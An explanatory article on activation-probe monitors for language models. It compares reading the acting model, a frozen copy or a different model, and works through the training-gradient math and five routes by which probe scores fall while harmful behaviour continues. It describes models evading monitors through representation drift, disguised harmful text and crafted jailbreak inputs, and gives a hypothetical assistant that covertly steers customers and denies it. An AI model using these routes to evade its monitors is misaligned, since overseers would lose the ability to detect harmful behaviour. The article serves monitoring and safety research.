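# Whether activation monitors should read the acting model, a frozen copy, or a different model

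## Activation monitors and the three models they can read

An activation monitor is a small classifier that takes a large language model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output, and scores them for something the monitor's operators do not want, such as deception, harmful content or help with a cyberattack. Many other monitors use a filter or a second language model to check the input and output text. An activation monitor can read the acting model (the model whose behaviour is at issue), a frozen copy saved earlier in that model's training, or a different model that processes the same text. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists the same options and calls the model that supplies the activations the "reader". The choice of reader determines what evidence reaches the monitor and how a model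 in training could lower its score without behaving any better.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's vector using the tokens before it, so a vector that at first represents little more than the token itself comes to carry information about the context. These intermediate vectors are the activations, one for each token at each layer. A monitor usually takes them from a single layer near the middle. For example, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

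A probe turns such a vector into a score. For a linear probe the rule is

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along it a given activation lies. Many probes then squash the score into the range from 0 to 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which gives about 0.73 here, and treat the result as a probability.

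Fitting the probe means finding w and b from labelled examples. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to build a probe for truth. The developer runs true and false statements through the model, records the activations, and fits a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. For deception, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, build one of their training sets from contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. The usual fitting method is logistic regression, which looks for the w and b whose probabilities best match the labels, with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising. A cruder method takes the average activation of the examples with the behaviour, subtracts the average of those without it, and uses the difference as w. Neither method changes the language model's weights. The probe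 is tiny compared with the language model. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), where each activation has 4,096 entries, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers.

A probe picks up whatever separates the two classes of examples, intended or not. If every deceptive example begins with an instruction containing the word "deceptive", the probe can succeed by detecting that word. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) guards against this by fitting its deception probe only on tokens of the model's answer, which is worded identically in the honest and deceptive versions.

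A response of several hundred tokens yields several hundred scores, and an alarm needs one. Take a ten-token response in which nine tokens score −2 and one scores 6. Mean pooling averages the scores and gives −1.2, so the odd token all but disappears. Max pooling keeps the highest and gives 6. Attention pooling learns how much each token should count. A second fitted vector, q, assigns token t the weight

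αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens, so that the weights add up to 1, and the pooled score is the weighted sum of the token scores. If the high-scoring token gets a weight of 0.6 and the other nine share the remaining 0.4, the result is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−2) = 2.8.

Averaging the token scores dilutes one harmful sentence in a very long prompt, while taking the maximum makes a false alarm more likely with each additional harmless token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) try intermediate designs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of misuse monitoring at Google DeepMind. One of these designs takes weighted averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. Other monitors skip pooling and read only the last token. With any of these methods, the operator picks a threshold, and a score above it triggers a response,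 such as a refusal or a closer check by a monitor that uses more compute.

### The three placements as procedures

Monitoring adds very little computation when the monitor reads the acting model. The probe uses activations from the forward pass (one trip through all the model's layers) that the acting model runs to respond to the prompt. Because the model would run this pass anyway, McKenzie and colleagues count the activations as free. The monitor produces a score alongside the response, or before it if the monitor covers only the prompt, like the one Kramár's team built.

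Reading a frozen copy requires a separate forward pass. After the acting model writes its response, the operator feeds the prompt and response to the frozen copy, which processes them without generating text, and the probe scores the copy's activations. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) uses this arrangement to train models out of padding, meaning reasoning steps that continue after the correct answer is already recoverable from the text. The model in training writes a response, a copy with the original weights processes the same text, and the probe's score determines whether the response earns any reward.

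A monitor can also read a different model instead of a frozen copy. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses such a model, called the observer, to find statements in a response that the source documents do not support. The observer processes the documents, the question and the response as one text in a single forward pass. The probe then averages the observer's middle-layer activations over the response tokens and outputs the probability that the response contains something unsupported. Because this method needs only the acting model's text, the acting model can be a commercial one whose activations are private. The memory controller in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* also relies on not needing the acting model's activations, since its probes read a separate frozen model while another model carries out the agent's task.

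A probe is specific to the model that supplied its training activations. Each entry of w corresponds to an entry in that model's vectors, and the 900th entry in one model has no particular relation to the 900th in an unrelated one. Using a different model therefore requires fitting a new probe. Smaller mismatches also matter. Rathmayr and colleagues insist on using the same text template and numerical precision when running the probe as when fitting it.

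Reading with a frozen copy or a different model relies on a technique called teacher forcing. When a language model generates text, it repeatedly computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, and appends it. Under teacher forcing, the model instead processes a given text, whether or not it would have chosen those tokens. The name comes from the training of older, recurrent networks, where the trainer feeds in the correct sequence instead of the network's own guesses. The technique is quick for present-day models because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a model given the whole text can process all positions in parallel instead of one at a time, as generation requires.

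Teacher forcing guarantees only that the reader processes the same text as the acting model. If a copy has exactly the acting model's weights and receives exactly the same context, its activations match the acting model's apart from rounding. Once training has changed the acting model, the copy's activations show how the earlier version represents the words, which may differ from what the current version computed while writing them. An unrelated model's activations don't match the acting model's to begin with. Any reader also lacks whatever was in the acting model's context but the operator left out of the transcript.

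### Watching a model and training one

A monitor can watch a deployed model and raise an alarm, which is the more familiar use, or it can supply a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces many responses, a reward function grades them, and each update makes responses like the better-graded ones more likely. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses monitors in both ways to reduce hallucination, the confident assertion of false claims. One set of probes flags doubtful claims in the policy's writing. Another set grades the policy's attempts to retract or correct them, and during training this second set reads the original model's activations, not the policy's.

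The choice of reader matters more in training because the score then affects the weights. A deployed model does not change in response to its monitor's score, although users may search for inputs that evade the monitor. In training, any change that lowers the score is rewarded, whether or not the unwanted behaviour has stopped. If the monitor reads the policy's own activations, an update can change both the text the policy writes and the activations it computes for a given text, so the score can fall while the text stays the same. If the reader is a frozen copy or a different model, only a change in the text can change the score. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on training a model to write practice problems, gives this as the reason for scoring with a frozen copy. The argument follows from the setup and needs no experiment, but it leaves open whether the policy can find text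 that the fixed reader scores wrongly.

The score can also enter training either attached or detached. An attached score lets the training gradient (the signal used to adjust each weight) pass back through the probe into the activations, while a detached score enters the reward as a plain number. Fel and colleagues, who separate the two effects in a formula for the gradient, warn that detaching the score does not freeze the reader. When a policy reads itself, its activations still change with every update.

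### Two things that can be frozen

The word "frozen" causes a good deal of confusion, because it can apply to the probe or to the model the probe reads. A frozen probe keeps its w and b. A frozen reader keeps the language model's weights. Either can stay fixed while the other changes, and all four combinations are in use:

- Frozen probe, changing reader: Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fits probes on a base model and applies them unaltered after developers have fine-tuned or compressed it.
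- Frozen probe, frozen reader: Parekh and Goyal fit their probe once and apply it to the same saved model throughout training.
- Refitted probe, changing reader: in the main method of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the probe gets further fitting after every update to the policy it reads.
- Refitted probe, frozen reader: Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, test a detector for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) in which a small classifier learns afresh each week on top of a Llama model with fixed weights.

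The same phrase can thus describe quite different experiments. The "frozen probe" in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reads a new version of the model at each stage of training, so it can go out of date as the model's activations change. The one in *Drop the Act* always reads the same model, so the same text always gets the same score, and the probe can go out of date only if the kind of text changes. Jailbreaks do change as people invent new ones, so a detector may need refitting even when the model it reads stays fixed. A deployed model also counts as a frozen reader between updates, even when it is the model being monitored.

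### Measuring a monitor

The most common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Bajwa and Poesio define it as the probability that a randomly chosen example with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. For example, if three deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of one deceptive and one honest response. The 0.9 response scores higher than all four honest ones, and the 0.7 and 0.4 responses each score higher than three, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold.

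An operator needs to choose a threshold and know how many false alarms it produces. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of bad cases the monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% of harmless cases. With 1,000 harmless responses and 50 deceptive ones, the operator sets the threshold so that no more than 10 harmless responses score above it. If 30 of the deceptive responses score above it, recall is 60%.

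The two measures can differ widely. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 harmless responses score above every deceptive one, and the other 980 score below every deceptive one. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that allows only 10 false alarms must be higher than every deceptive response's score, so recall at 1% is zero. Recall at 1% also depends on which harmless cases set the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use ordinary chat unrelated to deception, and harmless conversations about lying might well push the threshold higher.

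When training changes the reader, we can measure both the original probe, which keeps its w and b from before training, and a refitted probe, which is fitted on the trained model's activations. Suppose activations have just two entries. Before training, deceptive responses sit at (1, 0) and honest ones at (0, 0), and the original probe, with w = (1, 0) and b = −0.5, gives them 0.5 and −0.5. Training then moves the deceptive responses to (0, 1). The original probe now gives every response −0.5, so its AUROC is 0.5. A refitted probe with w = (0, 1) has an AUROC of 1.0, because the information is still in the layer but in a different direction.

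In a milder failure, training shifts the probe's scores without changing their ranking. Suppose deceptive responses scored 2 and honest ones −2, and training lowers every score by 3. The original probe still has an AUROC of 1.0, but deceptive responses now score −1, so an alarm set at zero no longer goes off. *Honesty Is a Race* reports the original probe's accuracy at its old cutoff separately from its AUROC, which makes such a shift visible.

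Fel and colleagues arrange such checks in five levels by how much of the original monitor the tester may replace. The strictest level reuses the original probe, and the next allows a linear refit. The looser levels allow a nonlinear probe, then another layer, and finally another model. Success at the last level shows that a different model can recognise the behaviour from the text, but not that the trained model's own activations still reveal it.

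## The routes by which a monitor's score can fall while the behaviour remains

When a monitor's score falls during training, the policy may have stopped the unwanted behaviour. It may also have kept the behaviour but changed its wording, or kept the behaviour and wording but changed the activations that the monitor reads. Fel and colleagues derive a formula that separates changes in wording from changes in activations, and most of the differences between the three readers follow from it. They call a fall in score "circumvention" when the behaviour remains. They avoid the more common term, "obfuscation", because it suggests an intent to conceal, which gradient descent does not have.

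### The expression cost and its gradient

The formula starts from the expression cost, the average amount of an unwanted concept that the probe detects in the policy's responses. Suppose the policy answers a prompt with a response τ. The reader processes the response, and the probe gives token t the score sₜ. A function ρ converts each score into a cost of zero or more, and the whole response costs

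c(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ(sₜ)

where γ is a number no greater than 1 that gives later tokens less weight. The expression cost C is the average of c(τ) over prompts and over the responses that the policy samples.

The choice of ρ varies. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses ρ(s) = max(0, 1 + s), which is zero when a token's score is −1 or lower, and averages over tokens without discounting. A developer could also penalize only the highest-scoring token. According to Fel and colleagues, this choice affects how easily the policy can evade the reader.

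Training minimises the task loss plus λC, where λ sets the weight of the monitor's term, C. If the unwanted behaviour lowers the task loss, as when a policy earns full marks by cheating, the two terms conflict. A change that lowers C without altering the behaviour avoids this conflict, because the task loss stays low.

To see which changes can do that, take a single prompt and write the expression cost as a sum over all possible responses, C = Σ P(τ) c(τ), where P(τ) is the probability that the policy writes τ. The policy's weights always affect P(τ). They affect c(τ) only if the reader has the same weights. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's weights, the product rule gives

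∇C = Σ c(τ) ∇P(τ) + Σ P(τ) ∇c(τ)

The second sum is already an average over responses that the policy samples, so a trainer can estimate it from a batch of them. The first is not, but the identity ∇P = P ∇log P turns it into one:

∇C = E[c(τ) ∇log P(τ)] + E[∇c(τ)]

where E means the average over sampled responses.

The term with ∇log P(τ) is the policy gradient, the usual signal in reinforcement learning. Moving the weights against it shifts probability from responses with high penalties to those with low ones. The term treats the score of each response as fixed and changes which texts the policy samples. Trainers can also refine how they divide the penalty among tokens. In their experiments on harmful content, Fel and colleagues assign each token the discounted harm scores that follow it, since a token cannot affect the scores of earlier ones.

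The other term, E[∇c(τ)], changes the score of a text whose words stay the same. By the chain rule,

∇c(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ′(sₜ) ∇sₜ

where ρ′ is the slope of ρ. For a linear probe, sₜ = w·hₜ + b, so the score changes only when the activation hₜ moves along w. This term therefore pushes activations in the direction −w wherever ρ still has a slope. It puts no pressure on the perpendicular directions, of which a layer with 4,096 entries has 4,095. Fel and colleagues make the same point about their image classifiers, where a penalty on one direction leaves the model free to carry the same information along another.

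If the monitor reads a frozen copy or a different model, ∇sₜ is zero and the second term disappears. If it reads the acting model, the update includes the second term when the score is attached and omits it when the score is detached, so a detached update follows only part of the true gradient of C.

A method can also use the second term by itself. The loss stated in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* has no log-probability factor, although Fel and colleagues list the paper as an example of training with both terms. The method samples responses, treats them as fixed, and backpropagates through their probe scores, with a separate penalty for departing from the original model on harmless prompts. The policy's text can still change, because this loss alters activations that later layers use to compute next-token probabilities.

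In one control experiment, Fel and colleagues compute a loss on a frozen copy of the policy and pass the gradient back to the policy through its token probabilities. The gradient can change only which words the policy writes, because the frozen copy always processes the same text in the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy answers a harmful request with one of two texts. The blunt text, which gives the instructions plainly, has probability 0.8 and a monitor score of +2. The disguised text, which gives the same instructions as a scene in a novel, has probability 0.2 and a score of −0.5. If the penalty is simply the raw score, its mean is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 1.5. An alarm set at zero goes off for 80% of responses. A frozen copy saved at this point gives the same readings.

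Suppose training shifts the acting model's activations so that every text scores 2.5 lower, but the policy still writes the blunt text 80% of the time and the disguised text 20% of the time. The blunt text now scores −0.5 and the disguised one −3, so the average score from the acting model is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−3) = −1.0. The average score from the frozen copy is still 1.5.

Suppose instead that the activations do not change, but the policy starts writing the blunt text with probability 0.1 and the disguised one with probability 0.9. Each reader's average score is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.25. The table also includes the case where both changes happen. In every row, all responses are harmful.

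| Policy | Mean score, acting model | Mean score, frozen copy | Alarms, acting model | Alarms, frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Activations shifted | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0% | 80% |
| Sampling changed | −0.25 | −0.25 | 10% | 10% |
| Both | −2.75 | −0.25 | 0% | 10% |

In the last row, the acting model's reading has fallen by 4.25 and the frozen copy's by 1.75. The new choice of text accounts for 1.75 of the acting model's fall, and the remaining 2.5 comes from the activations. An operator who runs the same probe on both models can therefore tell how much of a fall came from each source, but not whether the new text is harmless or merely disguised.

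To compute the two terms of the gradient, let a set the probability of the blunt text through p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and let d be a shift added to every score. At p = 0.8, the slope of log p with respect to a is 1 − p = 0.2, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −p = −0.8. The policy-gradient term is then 0.8 × 2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4, so lowering a lowers the mean score. The other term, the slope of the mean score with respect to d, is 1, because adding one unit to every score raises the mean by one unit. With an attached score, training can lower the mean score through both a and d. With a detached score or a frozen reader, it can do so only through a. A real network has no such separate controls, and the same weights influence both the text and the activations.

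*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports the shift in the second row in a model trained with an attached score and a fixed probe. The activations of harmful and harmless responses move together along −w until the harmful ones cross the probe's boundary and the probe stops flagging them. The two groups remain as separable as before, and the model still complies with harmful requests.

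A different model may still detect the disguised behaviour. Suppose an unrelated model, with its own probe, scores the blunt text +2 and the disguised text +1. When sampling shifts towards the disguised text, the mean score drops from 1.8 to 1.1, but every response still triggers the alarm. This helps only while that model's score is kept out of the reward. Otherwise, training favours whichever disguise it scores lowest.

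### Why a detached score does not freeze the reader

Detaching the monitor's score keeps gradients from passing through the probe, but the score still changes the policy's weights through the reward. If the probe reads the acting policy, those weights also determine the activations it scores. The same response may therefore get a different score after an update.

Unlike the change caused by an attached score, this drift is not directed at the probe. In the worked example, the policy-gradient term is 0.4 before the shift. After every score falls by 2.5, the term is 0.8 × (−0.5) × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−3) × (−0.8), which is again 0.4. A shift that changes every text's score equally gives no text an advantage over the others, so a detached score does not reward it. In an experiment on cheating, Fel and colleagues subtract the average score of the 32 responses in each group before computing the reward,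 so any common shift cancels.

Undirected drift can still ruin a monitor with a fixed threshold. In one case from *Honesty Is a Race*, the reward comes from checking answers and doesn't depend on the probe. The probe was fitted before training to give positive scores to problems whose answers can be derived from the prompt and negative scores to the rest. In the ten runs from one base model that the paper classes as collapsed, problems without a derivable answer came to average between +2 and +13, which put the average one on the derivable side of the original cutoff. Problems with derivable answers still scored much higher, averaging +22 to +27.

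Fel and colleagues separate drift from changes in wording by saving a set of responses from the original model and running them through the policy at every tenth update. Because the words stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the activations. They find drift with both detached and attached scores, but attached scores damage the original probe considerably more.

Drift can also increase the reward for changing the text. If an update happens to lower the acting model's score for one style of harmful answer, the next update will make that style more common, and the detached reward will rise. This loop cannot start with a frozen copy, and Parekh and Goyal cite the stable scoring boundary as the benefit of fixing both the probe and the model it reads.

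### Five routes and three readers

Gradient updates can lower a monitor's score while the behaviour continues in three ways: the gradient can pass through the probe, the acting model's representations can drift, or the text can change. People can also lower the score, either as outsiders who craft inputs to mislead the monitor or as developers who choose which checkpoint to keep by its monitor score. The table gives a verdict for each route and reader. A dagger (†) marks verdicts based on reasoning alone.

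| Route | Acting model | Frozen copy | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the probe | Open if the score is attached, closed if detached | Closed†: training cannot change the score of a given text | Closed†: training cannot change the score of a given text |
| Drift of representations | Open, even with a detached score | Closed†: the probe does not read the drifting activations | Closed†: the probe does not read the drifting activations |
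| Change in the text | Open: training can produce degenerate text that scores low | Open: training can produce useless text that scores low | Open†: the policy can find text that this model misreads |
| Inputs crafted by an outsider | Open: attacks aimed at activation monitors have worked | Open†: the copy reads the same input with similar weights | Narrowed†: one input must work on two models |
| Choosing checkpoints by score | Open†: a low score may reflect altered text or drift | Narrowed†: only altered text can lower the score | Narrowed†: only altered text can lower the score |

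An operator can reopen the routes that a set-up closes by changing the set-up later. Prasad and colleagues point out that the probe could read a different model from the policy. They use the policy's own starting version, partly because they can then move the probe to the trained policy and avoid keeping two models in memory. In their tests, the reward probes worked about equally well on the starting version and the trained policy. Even so, a probe moved to the trained policy reads activations that have drifted. If a developer instead keeps a frozen copy but periodically replaces it with a more recent one, each replacement brings in the drift accumulated up to that point.

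### Changes in the text

No choice of reader can stop the policy from lowering its score by changing its text, because training also removes the behaviour by changing the text. The score falls when the policy stops giving harmful instructions, but also when it gives them in a form that the probe doesn't detect. Fel and colleagues conclude that a frozen reader prevents the policy from circumventing the probe through its representations, but not from gaming the score through what it writes.

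There is real evidence for this route, but it covers only part of the concern. After long training against a frozen copy, the policies in that paper answered harmful requests with moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases, which score low for harm but are useless. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, where a high score is the goal, a policy trained to write practice problems against a single fixed probe drifted towards one topic. In both cases, the text clearly satisfied the probe in an unintended way. Neither case shows a policy producing harmful instructions that a frozen copy scores as harmless, like the disguised text in the worked example.

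Developers can narrow the route by constraining the text in other ways. Prasad and colleagues multiply the probe's score by separate grades for legibility and for staying on topic, so a response that scores well only on the probe earns little reward. They report that their policy then learned the intended behaviour more easily than it learned to evade the probe, but acknowledge that more optimisation might change this. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* tries rewarding each problem by its lowest score from several probes, so a text must exploit a weakness that all the probes share to earn an undeserved reward.

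Because this route stays open, the score that supplied the reward is weak evidence that training worked. Parekh and Goyal train against a frozen probe, then use the same probe to report how often reasoning steps are padding. That rate could drop because the policy pads less or because the probe no longer detects its padding. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* avoids this ambiguity by never using the probe for evaluation. For its final results, it gives the new problems to the model that has to solve them and counts the successes.

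### Crafted inputs

The expression cost is an average over an assumed set of prompts, and an outsider can use a prompt outside that set. Such an attack changes no weights, so it works equally well against a monitor that was never used in training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests its trained models with two standard jailbreaks, one that adds an optimised string of tokens to the prompt and one that forces the opening words of the answer. Both are designed only to make the model comply. According to the paper, they therefore cannot establish security, since earlier research has shown that attacks optimised against similar defences can get past them.

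If the reader is a different model, the attacker needs one input that makes the acting model comply and the second model score the exchange as harmless. This is harder, especially if the attacker cannot examine the second model, but it may not be much harder if models share the weaknesses that such inputs exploit, which is why the table has "narrowed" rather than "closed".

### Choosing checkpoints by score

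Developers can let a monitor shape a model without putting its score in the reward. They might save many checkpoints and release the one with the lowest score, or change the training settings after a high score and retrain. Fel and colleagues count such changes to training settings among the indirect pressures that already threaten monitoring in ordinary training.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that choosing models with a detector is much safer than training against one. It compares two ways of looking for a French speaker. If you ask strangers to translate a French phrase, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If you put up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say a particular sentence in French, the first passer-by will look it up with ChatGPT and take the money. The test is equally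 easy in both cases, but the poster tells people in advance how to pass. Using a detector only for selection is like asking strangers, because the models were trained without reference to the detector.

How much selection helps depends on how common aligned models are and how well the detector separates them from misaligned ones. The post considers a pessimistic case in which 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are aligned. If 80% of those and 40% of the other 9,900 pass, that leaves 80 aligned models and 3,960 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has about a 2% chance of being aligned, which is double the original chance but still very low.

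When developers select checkpoints by their activation-monitor scores, the effect depends on which model the probe reads. If it reads each checkpoint's own activations, the lowest score may go to the checkpoint whose representations have drifted furthest from those the probe was trained on, and the developers will then release the model their monitor reads least well. If it reads a frozen copy, a checkpoint can score lower only by producing different text. Picking the best of 16 checkpoints also applies only weak pressure, equivalent to four yes-or-no choices, whereas a reward acts on every update. The pressure grows if developers keep rerunning the training until a checkpoint scores low enough, and at some point selection differs from training only in degree.

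A reply on the same site, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, notes that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect indicators of alignment. Some are better used in training and others held back, and what developers leave out determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards. The same reasoning favours keeping a monitor out of checkpoint selection if its readings will later be used as evidence. In their harmfulness experiments, both Fel and colleagues and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* choose checkpoints by a separate judge's rating of the text, subject to a minimum level of general ability. Fel and colleagues then apply the original probe unchanged to the chosen checkpoints, while the other paper fits new probes on them.

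## What reading the acting model offers: private information and low cost

A monitor that reads the acting model's activations may find information that the text does not show, such as an intention, a belief or something the model learned in training. It also needs almost no extra compute, because the model produces those activations anyway. The compute savings are large and well documented, but the information advantage is harder to establish, because most experiments that seem to show it also change things other than which model the monitor reads.

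### What another reader could miss

A copy with the same weights and the same context reproduces the acting model's activations. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-14B in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* Monitors trained on replayed activations did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on activations from the live run.

Only the acting model's context and weights can contain information that another reader lacks. The other reader may not receive some of the context, such as a system prompt or hidden reasoning, but an operator who has it can pass it on. The weights of a frozen copy lack whatever the acting model has learned since the copy was saved, and those of an unrelated model may lack much more.

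Suppose training teaches an assistant to steer customers towards one cloud provider and to deny doing so. When asked, it says it has no preference. A copy saved before this training computes the same activations for that sentence whether the assistant is lying or telling the truth, because the words are the same and the training didn't change the copy's weights. A probe on the copy therefore can't distinguish the two cases from this sentence alone.

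For many monitoring tasks this doesn't matter, because the text already contains the answer. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes truths that the transcript settles from truths about the model's own processing. Whether a response contains instructions for a weapon is of the first kind. Whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer is of the second. For a truth Y that the transcript T settles, Denamganaï proves a ceiling, which in terms of mutual information I (how much one quantity reveals about another) amounts to

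I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; T)

where H is an activation and Z is a description in words that a second model generates from H. The model computes H from T, so H cannot reveal more about Y than T does. The ceiling limits how much information is present, and says nothing about how easy it is to extract. A linear probe may pick up in one cheap step what a weak text monitor overlooks, so activations can still be worth reading for harmful content, just not because they are private.

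Denamganaï tested both kinds of truth on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B with natural language autoencoders, pairs of models in which one describes an activation in English and the other rebuilds it from the description. Monitors had to pick the true account of a conversation from among closely matched false ones. They were scored on a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. A language model scored 92 to 100% when it judged from the transcript, but only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it judged from the descriptions. The question about the hint can't be settled from the transcript. A linear probe found the answer in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

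*Would This Change Your Answer?* reports a similar negative result on a wider range of behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change what the model did. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". The agent could also consult one of three tools that translate activations into words or labelled features. None of the tools made its predictions better than the transcript alone did. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Neither result is strong evidence against probes. A probe learns from labelled examples of the exact question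 at issue, whereas these tools produce general descriptions. In the hint experiment, the probe succeeded where the descriptions failed.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

A model's private information may include what it knows, since two models can read the same question and only one of them may know the answer. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's own activations predict its mistakes better than another model's do.

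They gave questions to Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and marked each model's answers right or wrong. They recorded activations at every fifth layer at the last token of the question, before the model answered. To predict when Llama would be right, for example, they fitted separate probes on the activations of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and a model built to turn text into vectors for search. All four probes used the marks for Llama's answers as labels. They measured private information as the AUROC of the probe on the model's own activations minus that of the best outside probe.

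On the full test sets, this difference was close to zero for all three models on mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions. Gemma's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, which suggests that its representations are better in general.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models obscured a real difference. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Suppose two models, Qwen and Llama, agree in this way on 80 questions out of 100. A probe that perfectly detects when Qwen will be right, but contains no information about Llama, would still predict Llama's result correctly on those 80 questions and be wrong on the other 20.

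The control therefore tested the probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. The probes were still trained on the full training sets. Training only on the disagreements would have undermined the control, because the two models' correctness labels are always opposite on those questions. An outside probe could then score well by detecting when the model it reads would be right and predicting the opposite for the other model.

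With this control, a model's own activations beat the outside ones in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The lead was near zero in the early layers, became reliable a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there. This pattern is consistent with the model retrieving facts from its own weights. On mathematics, the model's own activations had no lead at any depth, presumably because a problem's difficulty is visible in its text.

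So private information about facts exists, but a monitor could do little with it. In a follow-up that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, the biggest gain in AUROC was 0.081, for Gemma on trivia questions at its best layer. The reported percentages imply a rise from about 0.48 to about 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Low scores are unsurprising here because models are least predictable on trivia questions.

The outside readers in this experiment were unrelated models. A frozen copy shares nearly all of the acting model's factual knowledge, so the gap should be smaller, unless the training in between taught new facts. The probes also saw no answer, while a monitor usually does. When a probe can read the response, the gap between readers seems to be modest. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) covers five models, each with a probe that flags invented names, dates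 and citations. Probes that read another model's writing mostly scored within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of probes that read their own model's writing. Probes on larger models did better on text from all the models, so a probe on a stronger outside model might outperform one on the model that wrote the text. Rathmayr and colleagues used an outside observer to detect unsupported statements, but did not fit a probe on the writer's own activations for comparison.

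### The same words in a different context

The experiment by Oldfield and colleagues comes closer to isolating the value of the original activations, because it keeps the model and the type of monitor fixed and changes only the context in which the model processes the words. The model reads an online post and judges whether the poster was in the wrong, while the user hints at one verdict. The monitor must determine whether the hint changed the answer. When the model says "in the wrong" after a hint to that effect, the label is positive if the model gives a different verdict without the hint and negative if it gives the same one. The transcript looks similar in both cases, though a negative label is more likely when the verdict is obvious.

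Each monitor is a small set of extra weights that switches on only after the exchange has ended and answers a yes-or-no question about it, so it doesn't change the activations it reads. To confirm that monitors can read information that isn't in the text, the researchers either added a random vector to the activations at the answer token or subtracted it. The monitors learned to tell whether the vector had been added or subtracted.

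They then trained separate monitors on four versions of each exchange, always using the labels from the original run. The first version was the original exchange, and the second added a system prompt stating that a finished conversation would follow. The third kept the wording but put the whole exchange into a single user message, and the fourth paraphrased the post.

| Model | AUROC, original | Lead over the best altered version | Lead over the paraphrase |
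|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.010 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.014 | 0.074 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.98 | 0.004 | 0.067 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.102 |

Monitors trained on the original activations did best for every model, although for Gemma-4-12B the uncertainty range of their lead over two of the altered versions includes zero. In a second task, text hidden in a tool's output told a coding agent to accept a pull request (a proposed code change). The leads over the best altered version were about 0.01 in that task. All the monitors did worse on posts where the paraphrase alone would have changed the label, but those trained on the original activations often had a larger lead on these posts.

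The gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers, a far simpler signal from the original run, did nearly as well on the moral judgments, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. It works there because a model that barely prefers the hinted answer probably preferred the other one without the hint. The gap was much less useful for the pull requests on Qwen3-14B, where it trailed the trained monitor by 0.38.

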